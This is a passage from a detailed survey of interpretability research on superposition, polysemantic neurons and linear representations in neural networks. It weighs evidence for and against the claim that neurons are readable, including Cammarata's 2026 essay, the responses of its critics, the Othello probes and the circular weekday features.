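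Another prediction is that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly on purpose to make a network fail. When directions overlap, an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up on one output. Elhage and colleagues found that the vulnerability of their toy networks more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that do not involve superposition.

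Stevinson and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues also review, added controls. In small networks trained on artificial data, the most effective attacks closely followed the pattern of interference between classes. When the researchers gave a network as many dimensions as classes, its directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. The evidence from image classifiers was correlational, and the correlation between attacks and interference grew stronger as the researchers narrowed the layer. Attempts to measure superposition in other networks have produced conflicting results. One team concluded that networks trained to resist attacks had less superposition, while another found that the number of features could rise. Both teams relied on sparse autoencoders. The controlled experiments show that overlap can cause vulnerability to attacks, but not how often it does in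 ordinary networks.

A third prediction has not yet been tested directly. Mixture-of-experts models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input, so extra neurons add little computation, and Elhage and colleagues expected features to share neurons less in such models. Shi and colleagues found no study that had checked this. The nearest result they report is from Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into several sparser ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights. The resulting networks were less polysemantic and more accurate on logic tasks, especially when each neuron had previously represented many features.

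### When features occur together

Most of the toy networks had independent features, but features of real text are correlated. For example, a text that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used real text to find out what difference this makes. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and listed which of them appeared in each of about 1.6 million stretches of text. They then trained a network, of the same kind that Elhage and colleagues had used, to compress and rebuild these lists. Each word was a feature, so the features had realistic correlations, and the researchers still knew exactly what the network had to store.

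In the original picture, overlap between directions produces noise, so the network should spread its directions apart and use the ReLU to remove the noise that remains. When features are correlated, though, overlap can help. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" point partly the same way, the presence of "December" raises the output for "Christmas", which is often correct. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports, when they used 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models. The months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months in which they tend to appear.

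Weight decay favours keeping only the 200 main patterns of correlation because this needs smaller weights. The squared weights then add up to about 200. If the network instead spreads the directions apart and filters the interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000.

Researchers had already found clusters and circles of months in language models, which the original toy model does not explain well. Elhage and colleagues had found that correlated features sometimes end up side by side, but mainly in small sets of artificial features. Tests have therefore narrowed the idea that superposition spreads features as far apart as possible. It holds for sparse, independent features, but strong correlations can reverse the effect. The new experiment used lists of words, not a language model's activations, so the resemblance between its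 results and the clusters and circles in language models suggests a cause but does not establish it.

Correlation also makes the number of features less informative. If two numbers determine the values of twelve features, then two dimensions can represent all twelve without loss. This counts as superposition if the definition requires only that the features overlap and can be recovered. But the network is storing only two independent pieces of information, not the twelve that the phrase "more features than dimensions" might suggest.

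### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

Superposition was introduced to explain polysemantic neurons, so testing it includes comparing it with other explanations. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and reported that some neurons still became polysemantic. Because the weights start at random values, two features can by chance begin most strongly connected to the same neuron. Noise during training, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then keep both features on that neuron. This is called incidental polysemanticity, and it does not depend on a shortage of neurons.

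A rough calculation shows that adding spare neurons does not quickly stop features from sharing neurons. If 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs will share a neuron. If lack of space were the only cause of sharing, there would be no shared neurons in a network this large.

One test is therefore to make the network wider and see whether the sharing disappears. But larger language models also learn more features, which complicates the test. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* compared models of different sizes and found no single trend. Facts about people became more concentrated in a few neurons as models grew, whereas parts of speech and compound words changed little. Other features split into more specific ones. Since the study could not hold the number of features constant, these results do not favour either explanation.

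The models in which Bricken and colleagues allowed only one active neuron at a time are more informative, because that constraint ruled out superposition and the models still had polysemantic neurons. These models and the experiments by Lecomte and colleagues tested the claim that polysemanticity always comes from superposition, and the claim failed. Researchers more often claim that superposition is the main cause of polysemanticity in language models. They have largely inherited that claim without testing it, since nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. In 2026, some researchers also questioned whether neurons are as polysemantic as the field had supposed.

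### Storing features and computing with them

The residual stream mainly has to store features that earlier layers have computed. A block of neurons has to compute new ones, for example by detecting that "security" follows "social". Computing is harder because interference passes through the nonlinear function and can change the result.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to output the absolute value of each feature. The direct method takes two neurons per feature, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A network with 40 neurons can handle 20 features this way, and the researchers gave it 100. Each neuron served one feature when the features were common, but many when each feature was active only once in a thousand inputs.

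One arrangement shows how the networks limited interference between features. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and sends its activation to the outputs for A and B with weights ½ and 2. If B is −1 and A is 0, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct value, 1, to B's output and only ¼ to A's. If A is 1 and B is 0, its activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. Whenever A is positive, a second neuron pushes the total for B's output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

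Theory suggests that a network needs much more room to compute features than to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for networks that have to detect many pairs such as "A and B". Storing *N* sparse on/off features takes roughly log *N* dimensions, while computing them takes at least about √(*N* log *N*) neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need about 20 dimensions to store and at least about 4,500 neurons to compute. The lower bound applies to a network design of fixed depth and precision that can handle every task in a large family, so a network specialised for one task might need fewer neurons.

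Whether training finds such solutions depends on details that are easy to overlook. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU separately to 100 sparse features. Because it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that a connection bypassing the neurons had mixed the features together, and that the network could improve its score by correcting for the mixing. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

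Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large mistakes far more, the network spread its errors evenly over all 100 features. Each feature used between five and seven neurons, and each neuron served between ten and twelve features. To check this explanation, they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons that another feature used. In every pair they tried, the second feature became the strongest output. These tests narrowed the claim that small networks learn to compute in superposition, because the networks do so for some tasks and losses but not for others.

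For language models, the main evidence is again the compound words, and the claim has the same grade as the one about storage because it relies on the same assumed count. A probe can also succeed on a combination that the network never learned to compute and does not use. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently wide layer with suitable random weights already contains enough information to read off every pair of the form "A and B", such as "social security". A random layer spreads this information over many neurons, so it would probably not match the near-perfect separation that three neurons gave for "social security", but repeating the experiment on a model with random weights would show whether it does.

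## Were the founding examples of superposition misread?

Before anyone had trained a toy network to show superposition, the case for it rested largely on two examples from InceptionV1. One was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, and the other was a circuit that seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons. Nick Cammarata helped publish both in *Zoom In*. He later argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and his colleagues had misread them.

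He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, but he does much more than correct two old examples. He holds that a network's own neurons are interpretable, even in models with trillions of parameters, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder.

His argument raises three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the 2020 examples were misread, which concerns one vision network. The second is whether neurons are readable, which depends on how well people and tools can describe what neurons do, in language models as well as vision models. The third is whether superposition is absent, which depends on how many features a network stores. A network could have both readable neurons and superposition.

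### The cat, the car and the dogs

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues considered whether the cat faces, cat legs and car fronts that activated the first neuron had something in common. They decided that they did not, because the images they generated to activate the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared feature that they could see. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that appears in both cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

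Researchers could test this by showing the network artificial shapes, as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors. If Cammarata is right, the neuron should respond strongly to a bare V but not to a photo of a cat or car with no V visible. If it responds weakly to the V and strongly to whiskers, the original reading still holds. Cammarata would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

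The circuit matters more because it was the only evidence in *Zoom In* that a network moves a clean feature into neurons shared with other features. Cammarata and Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it from their combination.

On that reading, some later neuron has to recover the car. Each dog neuron responds to cars only secondarily, but a later neuron could detect the car by adding up the right set of them. Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination". In his account, the neurons group things by pose, so the car and the dogs share neurons because their poses are similar, and later layers build on those neurons in the ordinary way.

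If no later neuron reads the combination, the circuit is not an example of storage, however its weights are explained. Cammarata adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second. The nearest candidate from language models is probably the group of three neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that together picked out "social security". But the researchers added up the activations themselves, and the example would count as a second circuit only if later neurons in the model also did so.

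The lack of a second example is weaker evidence than the missing reader, because researchers who already assumed superposition had little reason to look for more circuits of this shape. Most of them turned to sparse autoencoders, which search for directions. Still, the field accepted a general explanation based on one circuit, and a co-discoverer of that circuit no longer believes in it. The toy-model results don't depend on the circuit.

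### A neuron that grows branches

Cammarata's alternative explanation for polysemantic neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends during training to neighbouring patterns, then to neighbours of those. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last patterns look unrelated unless one has watched the neuron develop. The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, but at the time he had not watched neurons develop during training.

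If a network packs features together only because they rarely interfere, many other pairings would have worked almost as well, so we can learn little about what the network is doing from the pairing it ended up with. Under recursive generalization, by contrast, the pairing reflects how the neuron developed. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they were spreading into what he calls "reasonable, adjacent territory".

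A weakness of this account is that people can connect almost anything to anything. With the mixed neuron that Bricken and colleagues found, a determined reader could link academic citations to HTTP requests through web addresses, and HTTP requests to Korean text through Korean websites. As a control, researchers could mix the activating examples of two unrelated neurons and ask the same judges to find a path between them. If the judges succeed nearly as often as they do with real neurons, the paths reflect the judges' ingenuity. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training make the account harder to adjust to fit the evidence, because the patterns have to appear in the right order.

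Cammarata's strongest evidence is a new version of the image model. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. He blames design flaws that made the later layers "overflow", as well as weak tools for inspecting them. For the new version, he kept the size and training data the same but added improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

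This experiment is more direct evidence about superposition than a new interpretation of one neuron. If the original neurons each had several meanings because the layer had too few neurons, a network of the same size trained on the same photographs should have had much the same shortage. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In these networks, a shortage of neurons led to broader concepts instead of arbitrary mixtures. For example, smaller networks had a single neuron for all kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds.

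It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about 1,000 classes, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons (counting each channel as one), or roughly one per class. A language model has to keep track of far more than a thousand things. "Easy to interpret" is also a judgement. Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions can look meaningful too, so the same judges should also rate random directions from the same layer. Cammarata has put the new model online, which makes this check possible.

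*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives contrary evidence from AlexNet, where explanations based on single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to AlexNet's design too. But the result means that readable neurons are not a general property of vision networks.

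### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, an automated interpretability project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of language-model neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata compares this with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in which he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

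In the Qwen models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is called a pole, and each pole can have its own meaning. A ReLU neuron has only the positive pole.

| | OpenAI project, 2023 | Cammarata's audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | Whole neurons | Poles |
| What counted as success | A written description predicts the activations, with a correlation above 0.7 | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
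| Share that succeeded | 1.7% | About 90% |

Every row of this comparison changed at once. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and is about a twentieth the size of Qwen3-32B. The language models that write the descriptions have also improved a great deal since 2023, so some neurons that seemed unreadable then may only have needed a better model to describe them.

Counting poles instead of whole neurons is alone enough to raise the share that have one main function. If 90% of poles have one main function, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one main function at each pole. Even those neurons may have unrelated functions at their positive and negative poles, and someone counting whole neurons would then call them polysemantic.

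The two tests differ most in their criteria, so the same neuron can pass one and fail the other. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The audit counts this as one main function with weaker, related responses. Under the 2023 method, a language model would have written a description such as "references to the *Titanic*" and used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token. It would have predicted no activation for the steam engines, and enough errors of that kind would have pulled the correlation between predicted and actual activations below 0.7.

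Cammarata acknowledges much of this, writing that the share depends on the layer, on how many weak activations the auditor includes, and on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. When he counts only strong activations, in small samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He did not want to put much weight on a single score but kept one because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without it.

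He also gives an example of how the score can be too low. The audit tool listed several unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but the neuron often turned out to be detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Corrections like this are legitimate, but an auditor who rechecks only the failures can only raise the score. The successes need rechecking too, because some may have unrelated jobs that the tool missed.

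A fair comparison would apply the same method to both models. Without one, we can't tell from the two percentages how much more readable neurons have become, or whether GPT-2's neurons were ever as hard to read as the first figure suggests.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In November 2025, they showed that they could trace circuits through a language model using its neurons alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) published this work as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the latents of a sparse autoencoder do. When they traced how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, the circuit they built from neurons was about as small as one built from latents and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

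That result, from a group with no connection to Cammarata's essay, removed one practical reason for using autoencoders. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November 2026 and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

Tigges and colleagues named three outcomes that would have counted against the idea that neurons are readable: single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for a short description to cover, or descriptions might fail to predict when and how strongly they fire. Any of these could have happened, so this was a real test of the idea.

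They first checked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. But a neuron with five unrelated functions could be among the most strongly activated whenever any of the five was needed, so this result does not establish that each neuron has only one function.

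To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later ones use it, then grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by trace has an advantage over reading the activating texts, because texts that look unrelated to a person can play the same part in the computation. Tigges and colleagues say their method also changes the question, since they treat what a neuron computes as primary and whether its inputs resemble each other as secondary. They acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

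They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they evaluated and put the descriptions through three tests:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. Switching the neuron off damages the model's predictions, and at high activations the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
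- A model wrote new text designed to activate the neuron, and the neuron fired more strongly than it had anywhere in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of the three, because the description has to supply what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. The first test is easier than it sounds, since random text is rarely about Colorado and even the vague description "American places" would do well. Accuracy in a balanced test is also a poor guide to performance on rare events. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires in 10 passages out of 1,000. The judge will catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 50 in which the neuron doesn't fire.

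All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products that are worth more if large models turn out to be interpretable. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, in The Information, reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These interests are a reason to give extra weight to results from outside Goodfire.

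### One neuron, one contribution

Some of those results came from Anthropic, where researchers had done much of the work on sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. When a neuron fires, it adds its one fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation.

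One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would be a textbook example of polysemanticity. An automated description of when it fires did not mention the name.

In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This bears on superposition because, in the toy networks that learned to compute absolute values, a neuron shared by two features sent its output to both at once. If language models shared their neurons in this way, such double contributions should be common. However, the finding depends on which concepts the researchers considered related, and on whether their tool for interpreting the output vectors could pick up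 a second concept even when it was faint.

Shone and Dunlap also found that the meaning of an output vector stays roughly the same across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Facts may therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons in safety work. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

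Learned dictionaries may still contain something that neurons lack. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce a block of neurons' output from its input. Many of a transcoder's latents were copies of single neurons. The remaining latents included many interpretable concepts that had no neuron of their own, but they changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. They might be real features that neurons do not capture, or products of the method.

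### What the critics dispute

MIT Technology Review collected some early objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts, who studies language models at Stanford, considered it little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The news summary also listed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as a sceptic.

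Potts's first complaint overlaps with Cammarata's own description of the essay as a working hypothesis, and it was stronger in October than after Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Hilton's figure does not contradict the 90%, because knowing what most neurons respond to is still far from understanding what the network computes with them.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study. In all four families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the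 number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1.

At fifteen words per neuron, describing every neuron that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token would take more than four million words. That is too much to read, even if each neuron is understandable on its own, so researchers would still need to group the neurons into circuits or find the few that matter for a particular question. Potts's remark about the underlying problems seems fair on this point.

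The same check found that Goodfire's headline number depends on how one counts. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied sends each token to a few chosen experts, but it also has an always-on shared expert, which they left untouched. If the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If one ranks all the active neurons together, 12% are enough to stay within the same loss.

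Expert neurons can also look more selective than they are, because the router, which decides which experts process each token, may give an expert only a narrow range of text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens as when the router did. The researchers had not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They also plan to test the 90% figure.

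### Is superposition absent?

Cammarata's subtitle claims only that superposition did not cause polysemanticity in "early model organisms", the networks on which the field was founded. Neither that claim nor the later measurements rule out that language models store more features than they have dimensions.

A layer can be in superposition even if each pole of every neuron has exactly one meaning. If a neuron's positive side means one thing and its negative side something unrelated, the neuron holds two features that point in opposite directions. The smallest toy network stored two features in one dimension the same way. A layer full of such neurons would represent twice as many features as it has neurons, which is superposition by the field's definition.

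Recursive generalization does not exclude superposition either, because overlapping features can be related to each other, as in the word lists that Prieto and colleagues compressed. If a neuron for "diy" also responds to "do it yourself", one could call that a single broad feature or two related features sharing a neuron. Cammarata's evidence counts against arbitrary packing, the version of superposition in which a network combines whatever features happen not to interfere.

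Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, puts the boundary somewhere else. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer compresses features in the residual stream but not in its blocks of neurons. She has in mind well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. She gives four reasons:

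- Superposition everywhere would create too much interference.
- The residual stream has much more need for compression.
- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- VPD, a method that breaks a model into smaller parts, finds fewer active parts in the blocks of neurons than there are neurons.

The first three are arguments about what would be efficient, and they fit the theoretical result that computing with features takes far more room than storing them. The last is a measurement from a decomposition method, but the number of parts such a method finds may depend on its design, as it does with autoencoders.

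If neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, the case for superposition in the residual stream gets stronger. The smallest GPT-2 model has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers, all writing to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If most of those neurons stand for different concepts, and later layers can read the concepts separately, the stream must hold many more directions than it has dimensions.

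That overlap makes circuits harder to read even when the neurons are not. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the problem for components of any kind. Researchers can estimate how strongly one component affects a later one by comparing the direction the first writes with the direction the second reads. In a crowded stream, some of these directions overlap by accident, so the calculation gives a strong connection between components that never work together. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose two ends were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence, so Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer in which they could study such connections directly.

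In August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner and colleagues stated as background in the introduction to their note that "the basis of neurons is polysemantic". By November, however, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) had cited Cammarata's essay as motivation for studying neurons and their circuits directly. It keeps the hedge, saying that Cammarata "proposes" recursive generalization.

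## Has linearity been tested?

Superposition presupposes that at least some features are linear. But when researchers say that a network represents something linearly, they may mean any of four things:

- A linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
- Adding a direction to the activations changes the network's behaviour as if the concept were present.
- When several concepts are present, the activations are the sum of their separate vectors.
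- Every feature is a single direction.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that linearity is a family of hypotheses, and that evidence for one need not support another. This is easy to miss because a probe and a steering vector are both stored as lists of numbers, with one number per activation.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave a formal definition in 2023 that several later papers build on. It starts from the last step of a language model, which turns the context *x* into a vector *λ*(*x*) and compares it with a vector *γ*(*y*) for each possible next token:

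Pr(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*λ*(*x*) · *γ*(*y*))

The logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is then *λ*(*x*) · (*γ*(king) − *γ*(queen)). According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), Park and colleagues say that gender has a direction on the output side if this difference points the same way for every such pair of words. That direction works as a probe because its dot product with *λ*(*x*) gives the log-odds.

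On the input side, the definition requires a direction that changes the odds for gender when added to *λ*(*x*) but does not affect any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the next word is English or French. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this second requirement causal selectivity.

The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose that in two dimensions the output direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds for both gender and language by 1. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on language. The best direction for changing gender is therefore 45 degrees away from the best one for reading it, and even a perfect gender probe would make a poor steering vector because adding it would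 also change the log-odds for language.

Park and colleagues reconciled the two with a causal inner product, which measures angles so that independent concepts are perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that, in practice, this means correcting for the covariance of the vectors. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits the definition with putting probing and steering into one geometry. However, the definition covers only two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, and it describes the model's final step, whereas most claims about features concern earlier layers.

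Yao and colleagues show that in some places the angle between a probe and a steering vector can change without any change in the model's behaviour. Attention uses "query" and "key" vectors only through their dot products, so doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. If a steering vector and a probe in the query space are both (1, 1), this rescaling turns the steering vector into (2, 1) and the probe into (½, 1), and their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8.

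A similar slip can occur within one study. Arditi and colleagues estimated a direction for a model's refusal to answer by subtracting one average activation from another. In one experiment they added the resulting vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In another they removed the activations' component along the vector, which depends only on its direction. They reported the success of both interventions as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues point out that the two experiments treat the direction as different mathematical objects, though they don't object to either experiment.

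On the five-grade scale, the claim that linear probes can read some concepts has been tested and held, although a probe may succeed because of information already present in the words. The claim about steering has been narrowed. Steering works for refusal and for the Golden Gate Bridge, but Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that many of the concepts they tried did not steer well.

### The Othello case

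Linear probes usually succeed, so one of the best tests of linearity came from a case where they had failed. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. The training data did not include the state of the board. Li's team then used probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear ones did well, which suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

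If linearity was right, the probes had missed a linear code. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found one by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes could then recover the state of the board, and adding the resulting directions to the activations changed the model's moves as expected.

The labels mattered because a disc's colour is the product of two other variables. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. If we plot *m* against *t*, the two black cases sit at opposite corners of a square and the two white cases at the other corners, so no straight line separates black from white. A model could therefore represent *m* along one direction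 and *t* along another, and a linear probe for colour would still fail.

Linearity was tested on the Othello board and held. The prediction went against published evidence and could have turned out wrong, which is rare in this literature. A failure would have been less decisive than the success, though, because a defender of linearity could have proposed different labels. The result is more than a lucky relabelling because the new labels suit the task better. If the model tracks "mine" and "theirs", the same rule for legal moves applies to both players.

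### Days of the week on a circle

The claim that every feature is a single direction held up less well. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. To avoid counting a pair of simpler features as one, they called a feature irreducible if no rotation split it into two independent numbers, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or into separate features that never occur together, as might happen with dog breeds.

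To look for features that need more than one dimension, one study grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, some of the highest-scoring contained circles, on which the days of the week, the months, or the years of the 20th century appeared in order.

Suppose the seven days lie at equal angles on a circle, with Monday at angle 0 and day *k* at 2π*k*/7:

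| Day | *k* | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.623 | −0.782 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the cosine direction, so this direction alone does not distinguish them. Adding the sine direction gives every day its own pair of values. A single, slightly tilted direction would also give the seven days different values, but in the wrong order. At a tilt of about 13 degrees, the order is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. In the plane, the same rotation moves any day three days later, but no single shift along a line does this for all seven days.

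Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, respectively. At the token for the starting day or month, the researchers found the circle, moved the activations to the position of a different day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations.

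Chris Olah replied in a note the same year that the hypothesis is less about features having one dimension than about features occupying directions or flat subspaces and combining by addition. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. They found few other interpretable examples, and could not say whether few exist or their method missed them.

### Later tests of the circle

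A circle suggests that the points between two days also mean something, as they would on a dial. Engels and colleagues had some evidence for this, because "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B.

They moved the activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day's position and changed quickly in between. They then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the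 circle changed it by one to two hours.

When a prompt described a flight as leaving "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps either. When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This weakens the weekday example as a refutation of the claim that each feature has a single direction, because seven features, each with its own direction and a length that shrinks as the model's confidence falls, would look much the same. They do not make this argument themselves, and they warn that weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven.

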